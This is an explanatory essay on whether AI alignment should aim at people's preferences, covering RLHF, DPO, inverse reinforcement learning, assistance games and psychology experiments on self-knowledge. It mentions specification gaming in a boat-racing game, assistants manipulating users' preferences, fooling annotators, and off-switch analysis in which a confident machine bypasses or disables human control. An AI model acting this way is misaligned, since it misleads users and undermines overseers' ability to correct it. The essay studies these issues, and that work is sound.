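# AI alignment as giving people what they want, and the objection that people do not know what they want

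## What does it mean to align AI with what people want, and what is the objection?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system act in line with what some person or group intends, prefers or values. This involves a technical problem, getting a system to pursue a given aim reliably, and a choice of which aim to give it. Much of the field starts from people's wants, and tries to find out what the user wants and build a system that does it. Critics reply that people often do not know what they want, and that the wants a system is built to discover may not exist yet, or the system may change them in the process of discovering them.

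*The Two Merchants*, by the computer scientist David Bau (2025), presents the objection as a fable about two merchants who sell magic lamps. One lamp holds a genie that studies its owner's habits, works out what the owner most desires and supplies it before anyone makes a wish. The other holds only a light that shows owners where their choices lead. Nearly everyone buys the genie. Years later, its customers live in grand but hollow palaces, stocked with whatever the genie inferred from their habits. Nervous eaters have unlimited sweets, and people who avoided their neighbours have nobody near them. The few who bought the light own less but have learned which wishes are worth making.

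Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the story after Bau showed it his own research and writing and asked it to criticise how AI researchers conceive of alignment, so the story is not independent support for his view. In a few lines below it, Bau writes that the field is busy building the genie and so avoids the central difficulty of being human, which is that "we don't really know what we want." He would rather have AI that improves people's thinking. Bau offers no evidence for any of this, but the claim that people don't know what they want is common, and if it is true, it affects how people train AI systems at a basic level.

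### Six things an assistant could serve

Suppose an accountant in her forties asks an AI assistant to help her leave accounting and become a teacher. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) listed six candidates for what the assistant should serve, and in her case they quickly diverge.

It could follow her instructions literally, though hardly anyone in the field defends this kind of alignment. If she types "apply for every teaching job within fifty miles", the assistant applies for all of them, including headships and dozens of posts that require a certificate she does not have. Gabriel's cautionary examples are King Midas and a program trained to score points in a boat-racing game, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

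It could serve her intentions. An assistant that understands what she is trying to do starts with the certificate. People have long wanted machines like this. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes a command on early Lisp computers called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", which guessed what the user had been trying to type. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to try to close the gap between instruction and intention, but he worries that people can intend foolish things. The accountant may intend to resign on Friday without knowing that her training year is unpaid.

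Revealed preferences are what a person's behaviour suggests they prefer. For three years the accountant has bookmarked teaching courses and enrolled in none of them, and she opens every email about jobs in finance. A system that goes by her clicks will send her more finance jobs, and it might be right to. But the same clicks fit many different sets of preferences, and Gabriel adds reasons to distrust people's preferences even when a system infers them correctly. People choose things that harm them. They have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. And people who have had few chances learn to want little, a point he takes from the economist Amartya Sen. If the accountant's family always told her that she could never manage a classroom, her clicks will reflect that too.

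Informed preferences are the ones she would have if she knew the relevant facts, such as what teachers earn, how many leave, and what the second year is like, and reasoned well about them. To serve these preferences, the assistant has to correct the wants it observes, and somebody has to decide what the correction should be. And as Gabriel notes, following Hume, even a perfectly informed and calculating person can want to harm herself or somebody else.

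An assistant could serve her interests rather than her wants, meaning what is good for her, such as health, security, friendships and some control over her own life. That might mean shorter hours at her present firm. Gabriel finds more agreement about the core elements of well-being than one might expect. But an act, such as padding her CV, can be in her interest and still be wrong.

The remaining target is values, by which Gabriel means what the assistant morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. This target takes account of people outside the conversation, such as the pupils who would get an unqualified teacher. Gabriel favours it, using principles that let the user direct the system within limits, though he grants that this raises the questions of which principles to use and who chooses them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that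 his definition of values is too vague to build anything on.

The fable is an objection to only one item on this list, revealed preference, because its genie watches what people do and never listens to a wish. Few people now defend revealed preference as a complete answer, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that it is not sufficient. Bau's own sentence is much broader than the fable. If people do not know what they want, their instructions and intentions are also in doubt. The objection does not apply to interests, because something can be good for the accountant whether or not she knows it, but a system that serves her interests over her stated wishes is no longer doing what she asked.

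### What the defenders propose

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known definition of the narrower aim. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that by alignment he meant "intent alignment", the property that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do." This definition concerns what the system is trying to do, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant that enrols the accountant on the wrong course because it misunderstood her is still aligned. If it steers her to a course because the course pays a commission, it is misaligned, even if the teaching is good.

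So intent alignment does not require the accountant to know what she wants. An assistant that is trying to do what she wants will also try to find out what that is, and will ask her when the question is worth the interruption. Christiano admits that "what the user wants" is unclear and considers clarifying it part of the problem. Other researchers have raised an objection close to Bau's but more careful. They object that Christiano's definition treats helping people understand their values as a matter of competence, which makes it easy to see as less urgent.

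Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, comes at the matter from the design of the machine. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, restates three principles from his book *Human Compatible*:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

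Russell wants the machine to be uncertain about what people want because "we cannot necessarily articulate those values and needs", which is half of Bau's premise, so his proposal matches the genie's specification only on a quick reading. A machine that is unsure what a person wants has reason to ask and to let the person switch it off. Russell's mathematical model of this, the assistance game, has a version for people who don't know their own preferences. He also lists the plasticity of preferences as an unsolved problem. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Nathan Gardels reports that Russell considered one of Gardels's essays on alignment an oversimplified straw man, and the same criticism would apply to the fable if it were read as a description of Russell's position.

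His wording varies, though. A version of the principles in Scientific American has the machine realise human "values", not "preferences" as in the list above. Gabriel lists the two as different targets.

### How dominant is the preference view?

Sliding between the two words is normal in the field, according to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They call the dominant outlook "preferentist" and break it into four theses:

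1. Human behaviour is well modelled as roughly maximising the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function (a rule that gives each outcome a number) can represent.
2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and people should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system is aligned with one person when it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as it can.
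4. An AI system is aligned with many people when it does the same for their preferences added together.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe these as a cluster of views. A researcher can hold one and drop another, but they argue that most approaches assume at least two. One such approach is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a chatbot on people's comparisons between answers. Bau's objection applies to the theses about modelling behaviour and serving one person, but has little bearing on those about expected utility or combining different people's preferences.

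For dominance itself, they rely on argument and citation. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it by counting papers. The team, several of them at Google, started from four highly cited papers and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They excluded those that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two annotators then answered thirteen questions about each paper.

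| Finding | Share of the 94 papers | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% |
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75.1% |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51.0% |

Only 9% of the papers based values on principles. All four seed papers are about training on human preferences or feedback, so papers that cite them were likely to use preferences, and the 82% figure describes one research tradition rather than alignment work in general. The annotations are also less reliable than they look. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the question-by-question figures they report average about 70%. Two readers disagreed about half the time on whether a paper treats values as static, so the 53% figure, which is the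 most relevant to changing wants, is close to useless.

Other surveys support this less precisely. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a review of 172 papers, found that researchers often use "value alignment" to mean matching a system's behaviour to human desires, and that they use the term loosely. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a tendency to assume that preferences are values in concrete form. Together, these surveys are decent evidence that preference satisfaction is the working method wherever people train language models on feedback, but weaker evidence about what researchers believe. For example, the OpenAI team that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions wrote that their procedure aligned it with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and did not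 claim to have captured human values in general.

### Three claims inside the objection

Miya Perry, a psychology researcher and executive coach, made a longer case against the genie in *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea* (2023), two years before Bau. She argues that "human values" are neither fixed nor fully knowable. The values people can put into words are a late product of experience, culture and some trauma, and there is "no conceptualizable set of values that is truly invariant across environments." In a new enough setting, people who think they understand their values will be surprised by their own behaviour. Perry imagines interviewing a person who keeps seeking out abusive partners. That person would sincerely say they want safety and love, but an AI that took those words as its goal would do them no good.

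Perry's evidence is her ten years' experience of sitting with people as they introspect, which readers cannot check. Bau treats the gap in self-knowledge as the central human problem, but Perry thinks nobody needs complete self-knowledge. She thinks the wish for a final list of human values comes from a fear that people are too stupid or too wicked to decide for themselves. For her, aligned AI helps people explore what future they want. She sketches one such reflection aid, a chatbot diary that asks a dejected young man when he has felt this way before and helps him spot the pattern.

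Perry and Bau both run together claims that need separating, because what would answer one does nothing for another.

If the problem is ignorance, the accountant has a settled want but cannot report it, so there is a fact to discover. Perhaps she wants a life with fewer spreadsheets and more company, and "teacher" is the only name she has for that. Better questions and closer observation should make her answers converge over time, and a system that watches what she does may well learn something she couldn't have told it. Read this way, Bau's sentence is an argument *for* the genie, because people who cannot say what they want have more use for a machine that can work it out, provided it does so correctly and does not mistake nervous snacking for a love of sweets.

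Suppose instead that the accountant constructs her preference when someone asks her to choose, and has no ranking of teaching over finance before then. If she hears about the school holidays first, she picks teaching, but if she hears about the starting salary first, she stays in finance. Neither answer is a mistake about a deeper preference, because she has none, and more data about her past will not produce one. The assistant has to present the options in some order, so it helps form the preference that it then tries to satisfy. Its designers therefore need a standard for presenting choices fairly, which accurate inference cannot supply.

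It matters how much of people's preferences is constructed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which may be steadier than the preferences themselves. If the accountant reliably cares about being useful and paying her mortgage, an assistant could learn that even while her ranking of jobs keeps changing. But her reasons would not settle every choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democracy where one risks severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom. A person may find neither option better and still not be indifferent. They propose aligning assistants with norms that fit the assistant's role.

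People's wants also change. Suppose the accountant accurately says that she wants to teach, but two years later she no longer does. Somebody must then decide whether the assistant still owes anything to her earlier self. Her wants could change without AI, but the case is harder if the assistant caused the change, say by speaking warmly for months about finance jobs, which are easier for it to find. If its training rewarded user satisfaction, a user who comes to want what is easier to provide counts as a success. Inferring her wants more accurately doesn't prevent this, since a system that understands her well also has a good idea of what would influence her. A limit on the system's influence would help, as would a training objective that doesn't reward it for using that influence.

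Russell also separates the problem of deciding on behalf of someone whose preferences change from the problem of ensuring that an AI system has no incentive to change those preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He believes that the algorithms that choose social media posts already have this incentive and learn to make people's clicks more predictable. His source for this is a magazine article he co-wrote, so it is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

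## How do AI systems learn what people want?

To give the accountant what she wants, an assistant needs evidence of her wants and a rule for estimating them from that evidence. The evidence might be what she does, which of two answers she picks, or whether she stops the machine. The rule always assumes something about how people's choices relate to their wants, and Bau's objection casts doubt on this assumption.

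### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the system works out how to behave. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes behaviour, assumes it is optimal, and looks for a reward function that would make it so. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presents three algorithms for this. Two require a full account of what the person would do in every situation, while the more realistic third requires only a finite record of what the person did.

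Ng and Russell also identified the main difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. They called this degeneracy. A function that gives zero to everything always fits, because it makes every action equally good. Their remedy was to prefer the reward functions under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. A computer can find such a function efficiently, but there's no particular reason to expect it to match what the accountant really wants.

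The assumption of optimal behaviour is also too strong for someone who bookmarks teaching courses for three years and enrols in none. Most later work assumes Boltzmann rationality, meaning that people choose better options more often, with random error. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that a person chooses option c as

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

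where r(c) is the reward of that option and the sum runs over all the options c′ that the person could have chosen. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best. If one option is worth one unit more than the only alternative, the person picks it 55% of the time at β = 0.2, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3.

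A system can use this formula to infer rewards from choices, updating its estimate with Bayes' rule after each choice. Suppose an assistant starts with even odds that finance is worth one unit more to the accountant than teaching, or one unit less. She then chooses three times to open an email about a finance job and ignore one about teaching. Each choice multiplies the odds that she prefers finance by exp(β). After three choices, the odds are below 2 to 1 at β = 0.2, about 20 to 1 at β = 1, and about 8,000 to 1 at β = 3, where the assistant will probably stop sending her teaching jobs.

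*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) showed, in theory and in experiments, that overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. It also found that a β learned from data was a workable approximation for many systematic biases, which gives some support to defenders of inference but leaves open how far such corrections can go. Choices alone do not reveal β. Doubling β and halving every reward gives the same probabilities in the formula, so a careful person with mild preferences cannot be told apart from a careless person with strong ones. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating β requires a calibration reward, meaning some choices between options whose worth the researchers already know.

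Jeon, Milli and Dragan argue more broadly that the same formula covers many kinds of evidence. A demonstration is a choice among everything the person could have demonstrated. Pressing a robot's off switch is a choice to have the robot do nothing further rather than what it was about to do. Even shoes lined up by the door are evidence, because somebody took the trouble to line them up. In each case, the designer has to specify which options the person was choosing from and what each option means for the robot's behaviour. Jeon and colleagues warn that when the options are implicit the designer may get them wrong, which could easily happen with the accountant. If every course she bookmarked cost more than she could afford, enrolling was never among her options, and her failure to enrol is weak evidence about whether she wants to teach.

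The person in the Boltzmann formula has a reward for every option but sometimes fails to act on it, which is also different from not knowing what one wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes this distinction and models someone who is still learning what they want. It replaces the true reward in the formula with the person's current estimate, and assumes that the estimate approaches the truth, so that the average error shrinks towards zero as the person makes more choices. This models ignorance well, but it doesn't apply to constructed preferences, which have no true reward for the estimate to approach.

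### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Chatbot developers learn what people want mostly by asking them which of two answers is better, rather than by observing how they live. They do this on the theory that it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. Next, the model produces pairs of answers to many prompts, people choose the answer they prefer in each pair, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

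The second stage usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β set to 1:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula also works in reverse, converting a share of choices into a gap in reward. If people choose A over B 80% of the time, the gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 95% share gives about 2.94. The developers adjust the network until the reward gaps it produces make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

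Converting comparisons into rewards loses some information. If A is chosen 80% of the time, the gap between the two rewards is 1.39, whether one person wavers or eight people out of ten firmly prefer A and two firmly prefer B. An even split might mean that A and B are equally good, or that people cannot compare them. The formula also uses only the differences between rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices, so comparisons cannot show whether either answer was good. Lambert notes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the preferred answer is often just the less incorrect one.

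The textbook also describes how companies collect the comparisons. A labeller talks to a model, sees two replies and marks a preference, often on a five- or eight-point scale. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, but kept only which reply the labeller preferred for training, not how strongly. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs around half a million dollars, and a typical contract might deliver weekly batches for six weeks. Most labellers are professionals who work from long instructions covering priorities and difficult cases.

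The reward model therefore learns which of two texts a paid worker picked while following a company's instructions. This differs from what the accountant wants. She may never have met a labeller, and no labeller had to live with the consequences of the career advice. Some applications collect feedback from their own users, by showing two replies side by side or offering thumbs up and down, but Lambert notes that whether this is used for training or only for evaluation depends on the application. One can still defend the method as a way to learn what makes an answer clear, relevant and polite, since labellers can judge these qualities on the spot and the accountant probably wants them too.

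### Training against the reward model

In the third stage, developers train the language model to maximise

average reward − λ × (distance from the original model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from where they started, and λ sets how heavily to penalise it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data, so a language model that drifts too far may find bad answers that score well. Without the penalty, the model may also end up giving a single high-scoring answer each time.

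In the exact solution to this objective, each answer's new probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/λ). In the example above, the reward gap is 1.39. If the original model was equally likely to give answers A and B, then with λ = 1 the ideal trained model gives A four times as often as B, which matches the people's choices. The ratio rises to 16 to 1 with λ = 0.5, and to about a million to one with λ = 0.1.

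A weak penalty therefore turns an 80% preference into a near certainty. If the other 20% of choices were mistakes, the trained model does better than the labellers. If they came from people who wanted something else, or whose answer depended on which reply they read first, the model has learned to favour one reply almost every time even though the data did not establish which one people want.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective with fewer steps. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the trained model's own probabilities. One term in the result takes a great deal of computation, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only differences in reward. Developers can therefore apply a loss function directly to the language model, without a separate reward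 model or reinforcement learning. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and does so most where the model currently has the pair in the wrong order. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did as well as the usual pipeline or better. It still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumptions about people, so any flaws in those assumptions also affect DPO.

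### Assistance games and the off switch

With both methods, the learning about people ends before the accountant first uses the assistant. In Russell's assistance game, the machine keeps learning as it works. The two players, a person and a machine, share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to act well while inferring that function from what the person does.

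*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that assistance games should avoid two problems with RLHF. RLHF rewards an assistant for answers that annotators rate highly one turn at a time, which discourages clarifying questions, and annotators can be fooled. In an assistance game, the assistant's score depends on the person's true reward rather than their approval, so it gains nothing by fooling them and can raise its score by asking questions.

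The best-known result concerns whether a machine would let a person switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide. Suppose the assistant has drafted the accountant's resignation letter. It estimates a 0.6 probability that sending the letter is worth +10 to her and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −20.

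| The assistant's choice | If sending is good (0.6) | If sending is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the letter | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Show her the letter and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The last row shows the case where she judges correctly, letting the letter go when it is good for her and stopping it when it is not. Her decision then gives the assistant information it lacked, and waiting is worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad.

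Now suppose that she judges wrongly with probability e. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e. This falls to zero at e = 3/7, or about 43%, and above that the assistant does better to switch off and send nothing. So the case for deference depends on how well people judge what they want. The margin here looks generous, since she needs to judge only a little better than chance.

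The amount of human error the assistant should tolerate falls quickly as it becomes more confident. If it puts the chance that sending is good at 0.9, sending at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11e, so it should bypass her once she errs more than about 18% of the time. At 0.99 the limit is about 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. That is sensible for toddlers, but the same arithmetic applies to an adult whom the machine judges to be confused about her own career, and the machine's confidence may be mistaken. Making the machine as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a machine with no information about what people want is useless, and extra uncertainty does more harm the more actions the machine has to choose among.

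Their own model of human error is more optimistic than a flat error rate, because it assumes people err less as the stakes rise. At a noise level where she wrongly stops the good letter 27% of the time, she lets the bad one through only 12% of the time, and waiting is still worth about 3.4. The assumption may be right for slips of attention, but it's much less obviously right for resigning from a career, where the stakes are high and the difficulty is that she has never done it before. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped the assumption as typically unrealistic and solved the game for any pattern of belief and error, finding that the robot's best choice depends on five statistics.

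Two further limits matter more for Bau's objection. First, in the game, her decision is the only source of information about what she wants. If there were other sources, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, a machine might have reason to disable the switch, study her further and then decide for itself. Second, e is the chance that she misjudges what the letter is worth to her, so it is defined only if there is a fact about what the letter is worth to her. If she has a preference but is unsure what it is, e is higher, and the calculation shows how much that weakens the case for asking her. If she has no preference until the assistant shows her the letter, e is undefined, and the result gives no reason either to defer to her or to overrule her.

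### Do assistance games work in practice?

For years, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy worlds with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400 possible goals in a version of Minecraft, the block-building game. A person and an assistant build a house by placing or breaking blocks in a small grid, but only the person sees the blueprint. They share a reward of +1 for each correct change and −1 for each wrong one.

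A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed almost completely because nearly every block it placed early in training was wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may then earn more reward by stopping the person from building.

The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible moves. A neural network predicts which blocks will be in the house a person is building and what the person will do next, and the search uses those predictions to choose the assistant's move. In tests with a simulated builder, the assistant reduced the builder's actions from about 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house. An assistant trained to imitate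 an expert helper, as in the first stage of RLHF, saved only about four actions.

The researchers needed a simulated person to train the assistant, so they compared eight simulations. Two assumed that people maximise reward, one perfectly and one with Boltzmann noise. Both predicted real players badly, and the assistants trained with them did worst. The best simulations combined planning with imitation of recorded play from only 18 sessions with five people. This is evidence against relying on the Boltzmann formula, even for a task as simple as copying a house from a blueprint.

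Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three helpers, without being told which helper was which. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. With AssistanceZero, they also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them. The study was small, and it did not include a full RLHF system because Laidlaw and colleagues found RLHF hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft.

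The experiment is still good evidence that a machine can infer a complicated goal from behaviour and help with it. But every participant had the blueprint on the screen. Nobody had to work out what sort of house they wanted or changed their mind while building it, so the experiment has no bearing on people who do not know what they want. For future work, Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots in a way that would also set the goal in advance. One language model would play a user with a written task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it.

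### What trains current models?

No published figure shows how much of current training relies on human preferences. Lambert (2026) writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Companies disclose little more. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning", chats from users who press a feedback button or allow the company to use their data, and synthetic text written by other models. Anthropic gives no proportions and doesn't specify whether the preference data came from people or models.

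Frontier models are still trained on preference data, but the preferences need not come from people. With AI feedback, a language model compares the answers, often using a rubric or a set of written principles. According to Lambert, many teams new to RLHF skip human data because of its cost and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. Lambert expects AI feedback to take over more of the work. Apart from comparisons, people now mainly supply prompts and very difficult tasks.

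Some training needs no comparisons. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a mathematical answer against the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests. In small controlled experiments, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found that this works only if the original model already produces the right behaviour often enough for the training to reinforce it (*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*). The method also still requires some judgements about what people want. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that a check for correctness doesn't settle what else to reward, such as style or length, or by how much.

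For open-ended tasks, developers have recently turned to rubrics, which break the quality of an answer into separate criteria. A language model scores each criterion, and the system combines the scores into one reward. People's preferences can inform the rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model trained to write rubrics, which the researchers tested by checking whether its rubrics ranked reports the way people had.

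| Training signal | What assigns the reward | Where people's judgements enter |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | A reward model fitted to labellers' choices | The choices, and the instructions behind them |
| AI comparisons | A language model, often with written principles | The principles, and any human feedback used to train the judge |
| Checked tasks | A program with a known answer or a set of tests | The selection of tasks and tests |
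| Rubrics | A language model scoring separate criteria | The criteria, which may be fitted to human preferences |

The shift towards tasks that a program can check matters less for the accountant than for a programmer, because no program can check whether she should become a teacher. An assistant learns how to answer her from comparisons, principles and rubrics, which record what somebody else thought a good answer would look like.

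## What is the evidence that people do not know what they want?

Reward models are trained as if each labeller's choice were a noisy reading of a preference the labeller already has. Psychologists were questioning that assumption long before anyone trained a chatbot, and their experiments are the best available support for Bau's claim. But the experiments support different versions of it. Some bear on whether people are ignorant of their preferences, some on whether people construct preferences when asked to choose, and some on whether preferences change. Several of the most famous experiments test something narrower than what people want.

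### Ignorance

In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said it had not. A companion study, in which 378 people compared four different nightgowns, also found a preference for items on the right.

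In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the related pair doubled the share of target answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

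People also said they were influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. In a third study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how much the scene moved readers, but 86% of those who had read the description said it added to the impact.

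Nisbett and Wilson admit they mostly chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. They also concede that a cue that raises the frequency of an answer from 10% to 20% may be one cause among several, so a student who credited his mother's shopping could have been largely right. And the people at the stocking table may have denied that position affected their choice to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds the philosophical objection that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the deciding itself, which is what introspection is properly about.

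A more serious limit for Bau's purposes is that these studies test whether people know their reasons. The shoppers knew they wanted the best stockings. Likewise, if teaching appeals to the accountant because of a film she has forgotten, she could be quite wrong about why it appeals to her and still be right that it does.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, came closer to testing whether people know what they want, in five studies with 1,144 people. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, with each option described by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared those reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and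 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. The team also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

That accuracy was partly due to about half the people choosing homes looking at a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without the single-attribute choosers, though, the averages fell only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified their method correctly, compared with 17% expected from guessing. The participants also knew from the start that they should watch how they chose. The researchers gave them the list of attributes, whereas a person wondering whether to leave accounting has to notice for herself what to weigh.

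One comparison bears directly on Bau's genie, which learns by watching. The team showed a separate group of people all of one earlier participant's choices and paid them for working out that participant's weights. These observers did clearly worse than the choosers, whose own reports explained two to five times as much of the variation. So people know things about their wants that a human observer doesn't easily pick up. But the benchmark came from a model fitted to the choices, so a machine could have recovered it by watching. For someone renting a home, asking them what they want and watching them choose give much the same answer.

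Experiments on choice blindness seem to be stronger evidence against self-knowledge. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of 354 such trials, and in no more than 26% when everything they said afterwards was counted. They defended the wrong face with as much detail and confidence as a face they had chosen, and some cited features that only the wrong face had.

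*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea. Tasters noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the experimenters exchanged cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a computerised version in Singapore with typed explanations, where the immediate detection rate was 16.9%, close to the rate in the original study. The effect has therefore replicated fairly well, assuming that people who said nothing about a swap had not noticed it.

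Choice-blindness experiments, which secretly swap what people chose, may not show that people do not know what they want, because people may notice a swap without objecting. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the researchers swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants correctly picked out 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also grown larger on swapped trials where they said nothing. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with visible surprise, and then gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

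Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people notice swaps without reporting them, but their second experiment does not support so strong a claim. It used faces, as the original study did, and 23 participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not objected to, though their pupils still widened. So some of the blindness is probably real, but less than the 13% figure suggests. In both experiments, people also objected more often when they had been confident of their choice. We can learn little about people's strong wants from a mild preference between two strangers' faces.

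Anyone choosing a future also has to predict how it will feel. In *Immune neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked several hundred students to rate their general happiness from 1 to 7. Those who had never been through a break-up predicted an average of 3.9 for two months after one. The 36 students whose relationship had ended within the past two months averaged 5.4, slightly above the forecasters' current average of 5.3. Students' forecasts were more accurate for a good event. Single students predicted an average of 5.8 for six months into a new relationship, and students in recent relationships averaged 5.9.

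Gilbert and colleagues surveyed assistant professors, who expected to be happier for five years if they got tenure than if they were denied it. Former candidates who had received tenure were not significantly happier than those who had been denied it, but the second group had only 20 people, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers think that people overlook their ability to recover from bad events.

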